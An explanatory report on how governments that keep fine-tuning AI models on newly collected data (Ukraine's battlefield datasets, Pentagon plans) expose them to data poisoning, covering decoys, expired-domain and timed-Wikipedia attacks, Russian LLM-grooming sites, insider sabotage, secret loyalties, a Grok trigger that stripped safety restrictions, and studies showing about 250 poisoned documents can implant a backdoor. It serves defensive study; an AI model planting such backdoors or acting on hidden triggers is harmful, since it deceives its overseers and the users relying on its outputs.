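# Keeping AI models trustworthy when governments keep training them on newly collected data

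## How government data comes to change deployed models

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Governments have begun to want these parameters to keep changing, because a model that worked well in January may not recognise the vehicles or vocabulary in the drone video, officers' notes and intelligence reports that arrive in June. An agency therefore takes a model that has already been trained, called the base model, and trains it further on the data collected since. An update pipeline is the series of steps by which the agency gathers the data, labels it, trains the model on it and releases a new version.

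Ordinary software changes when a programmer edits it, and an agency can control who has permission to edit. A model in an update pipeline also changes when the incoming data changes, which is a security problem because many people outside the agency can affect that data, including the people being filmed. There is little public information about real pipelines. The two best documented cases are Ukraine, which already trains models on combat footage, and the United States, where the Pentagon has discussed letting companies train on classified material.

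### Reading new data and learning from it

New information can reach a model's answers by retrieval or by fine-tuning. With retrieval, a search system finds documents that look relevant to a question and hands them to the model along with the question. The parameters stay as they were. With fine-tuning, the agency trains the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and the parameters change. In symbols:

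answer = f(question, documents; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and f for the computation that produces the answer. Retrieval changes the documents. Fine-tuning changes θ, through many small steps of the form

θ_new = θ_old − η·g

where g, the gradient, is the direction in which the model's error on a batch of training examples grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Stepping against the gradient makes the error on that batch a little smaller.

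Suppose someone slips a false report that a militia has disbanded into an agency's archive. When an analyst asks a retrieval system about the militia, the answer draws on the report, and a well-built system also shows the report as its source. If the analyst doubts the answer, they can read the report and have it deleted, after which new answers will no longer depend on it.

Now suppose the agency has fine-tuned a model on that report and 50,000 others. The false claim has slightly changed a great many parameters, each of which the other reports changed too, so nobody can find the claim by inspecting them. The agency mostly has to infer the flaw from the model's behaviour, which requires asking it the right question. The error may also appear where no one would look for it, such as in an assessment of a neighbouring region that never mentions the militia.

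Removing the false report's effect from the model is harder still. Deleting the report from the archive doesn't change θ, and the agency can't subtract the report's contribution afterwards. Each gradient depends on the parameters left by earlier steps, so the report also altered the effect of every later batch. The dependable remedy is to go back to a version saved before the report came in and train again without it, which is possible only if someone kept that version and knows which report to leave out.

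Retrieval still has risks. A planted document can mislead every user whose question brings it up, or contain text that the model treats as an instruction, and one bad file among millions can go unnoticed for a long time. Retrieved content can also influence training later if an agency saves a model's answers and uses them as examples for the next version. The advantage of retrieval is that the source of the damage remains a document that people can inspect.

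Governments still fine-tune models partly because some things are awkward to supply document by document. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence professionals, compares a base model to a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing of intelligence work. It describes a first stage of fine-tuning that uses unclassified military material to teach basics such as how to structure a brief. The case for fine-tuning is stronger with images. A detector on board a drone has a fraction of a second to tell a howitzer from a lorry, which leaves little time to look up reference photographs, so the information it needs has to be in its parameters.

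### One turn of the cycle

Updating a model that marks military vehicles in drone video begins with collecting files from many drones. A careful agency keeps a record, called provenance, of which drone made each file, when, and what anyone has done to it since. The agency can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that a later check will expose tampering. A hash can't detect a scene that the enemy staged for the camera, because the file itself hasn't been altered.

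Annotators then label the footage by drawing boxes around the vehicles and naming them. By this point an attacker has had two opportunities for data poisoning, which means placing or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Someone could have parked a decoy in view of the drone, or a dishonest annotator could have marked launchers as lorries.

No one trains on everything, so staff or a program choose which labelled frames go into the next round of training. A rule such as "keep the unusual ones" gives more influence over the model to anyone who can produce unusual scenes.

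Training starts from the base model or the last released version. Many agencies will want an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, because they can keep it on their own isolated machines. But they also inherit whatever earlier trainers put into it. Security researchers worry most about inheriting a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a topic, or, for the vehicle detector, a pattern painted on a roof. A language model whose backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use and testing is called a sleeper agent.

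The agency next tests the candidate model on examples that it held back from training and compares the score with that of the version in service. A backdoored model can pass easily if none of those examples contains the trigger. A probably more common failure occurs when the test examples come from the same cameras and annotators as the training examples, because a systematic labelling mistake then counts as a correct answer in both.

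At release, the agency can attach a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved this exact file. Machines in the field can then reject any model without one. The agency can also add an attestation, a signed statement about how something was made or what software and hardware is running. For example, an attestation might state that this version was trained on a particular dataset on a particular server. Signatures and attestations let an agency trace a model to the people and procedures behind it, but they don't show that the data was sound.

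The cycle then starts again, but the new version now affects what the agency collects. If operators mostly look where the model has drawn a box, the vehicles it misses will get fewer labels in the next round, and the following version will tend to miss them too. This can happen without an attacker, although an attacker who knew which vehicles the model misses could exploit the gap.

### Ukraine: training on incoming footage

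Ukraine operates the clearest public example of such a pipeline. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) reports that on 12 March 2026 the cabinet launched a project to let arms manufacturers and foreign partners train models for unmanned systems on real battlefield data, which Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko described as experimental. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. It says these frames were already being used to train the networks that identify ground and aerial targets in DELTA, the country's battlefield management system. Then-Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the datasets are "constantly updating", as The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported.

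The platform is now called Avengers Labs. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a dataset of 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones. Most of the data comes directly from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding to it. A detection system trained on the dataset processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time.

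That last figure is of limited use because the ministry gives no false alarm rate and does not explain how it counted the targets the system missed. Someone deciding whether next month's version is better than this month's would need both.

The ministry lists two uses among the most common. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course in the final stage of flight. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts according to the logic of its mission. In both, an error in the training frames can affect what the system does before a person has a chance to catch it.

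Since DELTA supplies most of the training data and also runs the models trained on it, the feedback described above could occur here. Whether it does depends on how the ministry picks frames for annotation, which it has not described beyond a preference for data of practical value in combat. The ministry must be picking only a small fraction of the footage. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* gives the scale of the inflow in its headline, and *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data into a world-first AI training hub* (Macaulay, 2026) cites the analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate that Ukraine had gathered roughly 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames amount to under 56 hours of video. The comparison is rough, since the frames need not all come from that footage, but it suggests that the people or programs choosing the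 frames have a great deal of influence over what the models learn.

Ukraine keeps the data and has partners train in an environment that the government controls, without direct access to the sensitive databases. Macaulay likens the state to a landlord. Partners receive a licence to train their own models on material that no private company could realistically collect. In return, Ukraine expects faster progress on autonomous systems for its own front line. In March it was still unclear whether or how Ukraine would charge partners.

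To take part, a company must have no ties to the aggressor state among its owners or managers, own no business there, be under no international or Ukrainian sanctions, and neither be located nor operate in occupied territory. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence refers applicants to Cabinet Resolution No. 310 for the full terms, and the first companies have signed. These criteria screen the companies that use the data but do nothing to establish that the data is correct. The ban on direct access is sensible for keeping secrets, but it also prevents partners from checking the frames for false labels. They must either trust the ministry's screening of the data or test the finished model very thoroughly.

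Britain was the first foreign government to sign up, on 24 August 2026. DroneXL (2026) described the deal as covering the full archive, and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* refers to access to the "database". Neither description fits easily with the March terms, and the British announcement leaves unclear whether British engineers will see the frames or only send in models to train on them. Most of the British use is still to come. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that, three days after the signing, a defence source told Janes the UK was considering the data for decision support and target identification.

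A British pilot that is further along combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor for guarding military bases. In August it was about to be deployed at a UK defence site. The UK government suggests airports, prisons, railways and energy plants as later customers. If that happens, data gathered in a war zone will help determine when an alarm goes off at a civilian power station, and its operators may know very little about where the data came from.

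Ukraine also has the Brave1 Dataroom, a platform for training and testing military models that is separate from Avengers Labs. The ministry developed it with the American software firm Palantir. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, indicates how widely the platform is used.

### The Pentagon: models in use, classified training still a plan

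The American military has far more users of commercial AI models than Ukraine's platform has partners, but most of their visible use is closer to retrieval than to training. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT's military version centres on chat, files, projects and customised assistants, for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics. An employee can upload a file and ask about it without changing the model's parameters, so a bad file affects the people who use it without altering the model for everyone else.

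Until this year, according to The Decoder, models on classified networks could likewise read classified data but not learn from it. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. This training would make surveillance reports and battlefield assessments part of the models for the first time. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only with a security clearance. Before allowing the training, the Pentagon planned to evaluate how well models did with unclassified data.

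The plan also makes it harder to control who sees secret information. A retrieval system can check each user's clearance before providing a document, but a model trained on that document may reproduce parts of it for anyone who can query the model. The agency therefore has to either restrict access to the whole model as strictly as to the most secret document it was trained on, or train separate versions for different groups. It then has to test each extra version and repair it if something goes wrong.

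Developments since March have mostly concerned deployment. In May the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* describes deploying the models for "lawful operational use" and doesn't mention training them on data from those networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises cleared engineers who will work alongside the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They could help with fine-tuning, but their presence doesn't show that any is happening.

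The contracts are more suggestive. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, obtained through a lawsuit, about July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, and the companies could receive benchmark datasets built around military uses. A company can test its model on a benchmark without training on it, but if it keeps adjusting the model until it scores well, the customer's data has still shaped the model, though less directly. Later versions of the contracts list further deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, so it is unclear whether any involve training on classified data. The classified training sites are therefore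 best treated as a plan that may or may not have gone ahead without public disclosure.

Companies were fine-tuning models for defence users well before the plan. In November 2024, DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* described a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that Scale AI had spent a year adapting to tasks such as combat planning. Officials were already testing it in several classified environments. An agency that only runs such a model on a classified network needs to know what the supplier trained it on. If the agency then trains the model on its own classified reports, it is also responsible for that data.

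The base model itself can also change quickly. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models from all its classified systems, and in September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move was about 90% complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An agency that switches models can keep its archive of retrieval documents mostly intact, but it loses its fine-tuning, because those adjustments belong to one particular set of parameters. If it had trained its knowledge into the old model, it would have to train the replacement from its stored data, and any poisoned examples still in that data would go into the new model too.

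## Finding who can influence the data and the model

The permission settings on an agency's servers list only some of the people who can influence its model, because outsiders can affect the training data. For example, someone without an account on those servers could edit a web page an hour before the agency copies it.

The agency can find these people more easily by working backwards from the released model. It lists every file that went into the model and asks who could have changed each one and where its contents came from. It then asks the same questions about those sources, and continues until it reaches events in the outside world. For a pipeline that trains on both footage and text, this produces roughly the following list.

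| Entry point | Who can change what arrives there | What a change could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Thing observed | The people under observation | A decoy in view of the drone, staged traffic on a quiet road |
| Sensor | Maintenance staff, the manufacturer, an enemy who captures one | A camera that records the wrong time or place |
| Transmission | Network operators, an enemy who can jam or imitate the link | Missing or substituted footage |
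| Public web source | Anyone who can post, the site's owner, the buyer of an expired domain | A false article, a swapped picture |
| Labeller | Annotators, their managers, whoever writes the labelling guide | A threatening message labelled as harmless |
| Partner feed | The partner's staff and everyone who can write to the partner's sources | A false report with a trusted name on it |
| Stored dataset | Database administrators, an intruder with their passwords | Records altered after the agency checked them |
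| Training code | Programmers, the maintainers of outside software it relies on | A filter that silently drops one unit's reports |
| Base model | Its developer, anyone who has trained it since, the site that hosts it | A backdoor already in the download |
| User feedback | Everyone who uses the deployed system | Users who keep approving wrong answers |

A partner feed comes from another organisation's pipeline, where people may be able to alter the data at points the agency usually can't inspect. The rows also differ in how much data one person can alter. An annotator can change only the items they label, whereas someone who can edit the stored dataset can change every record, including those that passed earlier checks. It is therefore worth estimating, for each row, how many records one person could affect in a single update and who else would notice.

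### Influence without a break-in

People under observation can influence an agency's data without getting past any defenses, because the agency comes to them and records what they do. Most computer security assumes that an attacker has to break in.

The problem is older than machine learning. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos in their campaign against North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the project as mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground".

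Those computers did not learn from the signals, so a trick affected them only while it lasted. In an update pipeline, the trick also becomes a training example. If annotators mistake decoy launchers for real ones, the model learns to look for whatever the decoys have in common, such as a simplified outline. Correct labels don't entirely solve this. A model trained on hundreds of correctly labelled decoys may learn to dismiss anything that resembles one, and the enemy can then make its real launchers look like decoys. Similarly, if the enemy sends harmless convoys down a road every night for months, a model that looks for unusual movement will learn to treat convoys there as normal.

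The enemy usually can't see the labels or find out which frames were used in training, so it has to guess at the effect from what the other side attacks or ignores. There is no public evidence that an army has used decoys specifically to mislead an opponent's next model, but at least one military lawyer, Major Aaron Conti of the US Army, has recommended something close to it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he proposes corrupting rivals' reconnaissance data and expects this to work especially well alongside camouflage and decoys.

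Written reports have a similar weakness. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) argues that AI-written posts and fake satellite images are making open sources so unreliable that the US military should feed its AI systems structured reports from people on the spot. That would probably help, since staging a riot is harder than writing a false post about one. But an officer could still talk to a planted informant, or visit a village whose residents have rehearsed their answers, and then honestly write and correctly sign a report that is false.

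### Expired web domains and timed edits

Public web pages give an attacker more control, because the attacker can choose the exact words or pixels. Getting someone to collect the altered page for training is difficult, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it.

One attack works because the makers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. In the meantime some of the domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them and decide what picture each address returns. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets,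 they bought some expired domains and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but AI developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule. For the English edition, Wikipedia's software made a copy twice a month, going through the articles in a predictable order. If Δ is the time editors need to notice and undo a bad edit, the edit ends up in the copy whenever

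t_copy − Δ < t_edit < t_copy

A malicious edit captured in a copy of Wikipedia stays in that copy permanently, even though the live page is soon corrected. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that an attacker could time edits well enough to get them into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and smaller editions were often more exposed because the timing of their copies was easier to predict. Wikipedia would probably block an account long before it made that many edits, so these figures are better read as a measure of how predictable the copying was.

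The team looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. As a partial fix, maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes, so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed. This also throws away good data, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying each copy to give editors time to catch bad edits. On the English edition, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share caught from 50% to 90%.

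If a government pipeline scrapes the same sites every Sunday at midnight, an attacker can time false edits to appear just before the scrape. Varying the hour and waiting a few days before training would prevent much of this, though the data would be slightly older. Neither step helps if the attacker owns the site and can leave a false page up for years.

### The Pravda network

The best-known group of such sites is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives to explain why the developers of TildeOpen, a European language model, filtered the network's sites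 out of their training data. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some coverage, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), took this as evidence about training, although the NewsGuard statement that Meduza quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". Blocking the network's sites would help with retrieval but would not undo any training on their content.

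*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found a much smaller problem. On 22 April 2025, its researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 a set of 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those answers described the claim as unverified or disputed. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blamed data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up mostly bad ones. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

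This is good evidence of what chatbots did in early 2025, but it came too early to settle whether the network can change a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots in the April audit were probably trained on very few of these articles, at least from Common Crawl.

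DFRLab also tested whether older propaganda had made it from the archive into a model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a different Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese-linked network had accidentally kept most of its text out of the archive by loading it with scripts that the archive's crawler doesn't run.

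So state propaganda can end up in a model's parameters, though much of it doesn't. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab couldn't properly test Pravda's own articles, because most of them are newer than the model's training data.

Newer chatbots still have trouble with data voids. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reported in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false Kremlin claims in about 70% of 128 answers. This rate is much higher than 5% at least partly because GDI asked only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and counted answers that repeated a claim while disputing it. Mistral stated the claims it repeated as fact 48% of the time, compared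 with 28% for Claude. Russia had not taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but when GDI asked Mistral eight times whether it had, the replies ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites almost disappeared from the search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34, too small a sample to show a difference). One plausible reason is the laundering that Lawfare describes, in which a story spreads across so many fringe outlets that many copies remain after some outlets are removed. In a larger study by the think tank Demos, about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% refuted them outright (InternetUA, *ШІ відтворює російські фейки*, 2026).

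Data voids best explain most of what chatbot users have seen, and the network's effect on training remains unproven. Intelligence agencies are still exposed, because they often ask about topics with data voids, such as obscure villages and minor officials. If an agency fine-tunes a model on public posts about those places, it adds the material to the model's parameters, regardless of what the base model's developer did to keep it out.

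Other campaigns have the same aim. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, contain plans to influence search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks, according to *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israel-funded organisation that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to find. Israel has spent $1 billion on influencing opinion worldwide, including an unspecified amount on chatbots, according to *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026). These reports are good evidence that the campaigns intend to influence chatbots, but provide little evidence of whether they succeed.

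In some languages, a government can influence training data through its state media, with little need for a special campaign. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data available for training models in Uyghur. Choosing a friendly supplier may not protect against such influence. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) asked four models, fine-tuned by different groups from the same base model, about ten disputed wartime narratives. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to judge training data by its national affiliation.

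### Attackers outside and inside the agency

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could also affect civilian uses of data. They note that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions. An enemy gains more by corrupting a body of data when more decisions depend on it. Defense One (2024) reported a related warning from the AI Now Institute, which argued that adversaries could easily game commercial models in military use.

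The idea also has supporters in the US. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Conti argues that American agencies should covertly poison rivals' military AI, and considers a compromised engineer on the other side both the riskiest route and the one most likely to succeed. This is one officer's opinion, not US policy, but a security manager could read it as a description of what foreign services might try with the agency's own staff. International law may not clearly forbid such an operation. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, whether it breaches the ban on intervening in another state's affairs depends on what the attacker meant to achieve.

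Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a wider range of attackers, including states and their proxies, criminals who want fraud detectors to miss their transactions, companies that want to damage a competitor, hacktivists and hobbyists. Suppliers can also be attackers, or unknowingly pass on poisoned data and models. Hershkovitz expects a disgruntled employee to insert conspicuous errors. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is more likely to plant subtle flaws that last for years, which an agency would miss if it looked only for sudden drops in quality.

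Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which plants behaviour the attacker wants. The most extreme form of subversion is a secret loyalty, where the model works towards one person's or group's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee considers this the most severe long-term threat, although models at the time of writing did not seem capable of it. The threat also depends on training being able to reliably give a model a particular disposition, and on other people having difficulty proving the disposition is there. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but uncertain.

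Banerjee expects insiders to have an advantage, because the examples for the last stages of training come mostly from private sources and insiders can study the filters. Government update pipelines may reduce that advantage. When an agency fine-tunes on public posts, outsiders can contribute data to the last stage of training, after which there is little further training that might weaken its effect.

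Senior officials are easy to overlook because they can change a model without breaking any rule that the computers enforce. A director could revise the labelling guide so that reports about a political ally count as low priority, or drop a source that keeps producing inconvenient reports, and every signature on the resulting model would still be valid. There is no public evidence that an official has done this. A crude bias would be fairly easy to find because it would show up consistently across topics, as Banerjee notes of ideological bias, but a bias limited to one person or company would be much harder to spot. The list of people who can influence the pipeline should therefore include those who approve it.

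### How likely poisoning is

There are good reasons to doubt that attackers would bother to poison training data. Those who put material on the open web can't be sure that it will survive filtering, enter training or have the effect they want. Stealing a password, jamming a drone or planting a document for a retrieval system to find gives quicker results that the attacker can check. Hostile groups routinely use AI for phishing, malware and translation, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out, and Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversary poisoning a government's model.

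Hershkovitz presents four real-world cases, but only one clearly involves outsiders changing a deployed model. Three of the cases are the work of Carlini and colleagues, who altered no dataset, a 2018 research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and the Pravda network. The fourth is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016 a group of users fed it racist and inflammatory messages until it produced similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay is old, but its design was much like a pipeline that trains on user feedback without checking it.

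Banerjee describes a more recent case. Someone known online as Pliny the Liberator publishes prompts that defeat chatbots' safeguards, and xAI trained its Grok 4 model on X posts that included many of them. According to Banerjee, typing Pliny's name with an exclamation mark was then enough to remove the model's safety restrictions. The public posts seem to have created this trigger by accident, which makes it harder to argue that a deliberate attempt would fail.

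As far as outsiders can tell, the sceptical case still holds for hidden backdoors in government models, but attackers don't advertise successful sabotage and victims rarely publicise it. The case is weaker for cruder influence, because governments already pay for decoys, planted stories and propaganda sites for other reasons. Once an agency starts training on the data it collects, this material gives its opponents some influence over the model at no extra cost.

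### An invented example: 40,000 records a week

A hypothetical agency uses a language model to rank incoming reports so that analysts read the most urgent first. Every week, the agency fine-tunes the model on 40,000 new records from four sources.

| Source | Records a week | Share | Who can write to it | Who can shape it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' reports | 24,000 | 60% | Officers, supervisors who edit their reports | Informants, the people the officers watch |
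| Public posts | 10,000 | 25% | Anyone with an account, the platforms | People who stage events for others to film |
| Contractor-labelled items | 4,000 | 10% | Annotators, their managers, whoever writes the labelling guide | Whoever produced the items before labelling |
| Ally's records | 2,000 | 5% | The ally's staff and suppliers | Everyone who can influence the ally's sources |

A smaller source may be easier to abuse than the largest one. If 600 officers write the reports, each contributes about 40 a week, or 0.1% of the total. If ten annotators label the contractor's items, each handles 400, or 1%. A dishonest annotator therefore has ten times as much direct influence as an officer, and has probably been vetted less. Someone who runs 100 accounts and gets two posts from each into the collection controls 200 records, or 0.5%, and doesn't need to be hired. Shares this small can matter.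 DFRLab notes that researchers have compromised large models with as few as 250 documents.

Some people's influence isn't limited to one source. The database administrators and the programmers who maintain the training code can affect all 40,000 records, and the supplier of the base model affects the result before the first record arrives. The analysts may also belong on the list if the agency uses their clicks to decide which reports were important. An analyst who never opens reports about a particular smuggler would then teach the model to rank those reports lower for everyone.

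The percentages are also accurate only if the four sources are independent. Suppose someone posts a false story that a border crossing has closed. Informants repeat it to officers, who report it. The ally collects the same posts, and the agency sends some of them to the contractor for labelling. The story then appears in all four sources, so comparing one source with another will seem to confirm it. To catch this, the agency has to record where each claim began as well as who delivered it.

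## Estimating how much poisoned data is enough

The warning that 250 documents can compromise a large language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The study examined whether an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of examples. Earlier studies had mostly assumed a share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean planting hundreds of millions of words.

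If an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, an agency that doubles its data forces the attacker to plant twice as much. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, the extra data gives no protection, and collecting from more places gives the attacker more chances to plant something.

### 72 models and a few hundred documents

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. This first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power well, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model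 and dataset. For each combination, it scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and did every run three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was simple. A model was supposed to write normally until it met a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish. To check whether this had worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

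perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability assigned to each one. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of picks among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. The backdoor also tended to appear at the same stage of training in every model, after the models had read a similar number of poisoned documents.

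The figure of 250 is not an exact threshold, since the team tested nothing between 100 and 250. It also comes from tests of only one behaviour and one way of writing the poisoned documents.

Another set of experiments, which took less compute, used Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published saved versions from throughout its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one. If so, an attacker whose records arrive gradually and are shuffled among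 honest ones gets a fairly efficient distribution across batches without having to plan it.

They also resumed Pythia's training from three points, roughly a quarter of the way through, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each version only on poisoned batches. At the same learning rate, four batches were enough every time. Long clean training therefore gave the model no protection, which is discouraging for agencies because a good base model has been trained that way.

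### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Most government pipelines fine-tune an existing model, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to their situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples with anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones and ran each setting five times. The success curves for the different dataset sizes nearly coincided. The team fitted an equation to them:

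S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

S is the attack success rate, n the number of examples in the dataset and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β gives the count an attacker would need:

β = [ ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/S) ] / 0.151

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the dataset size only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which hardly grows. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the share needed falls from 3% to 0.034%.

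The team tested the German-switching behaviour on GPT-3.5-turbo, which outsiders can't download, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples), the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

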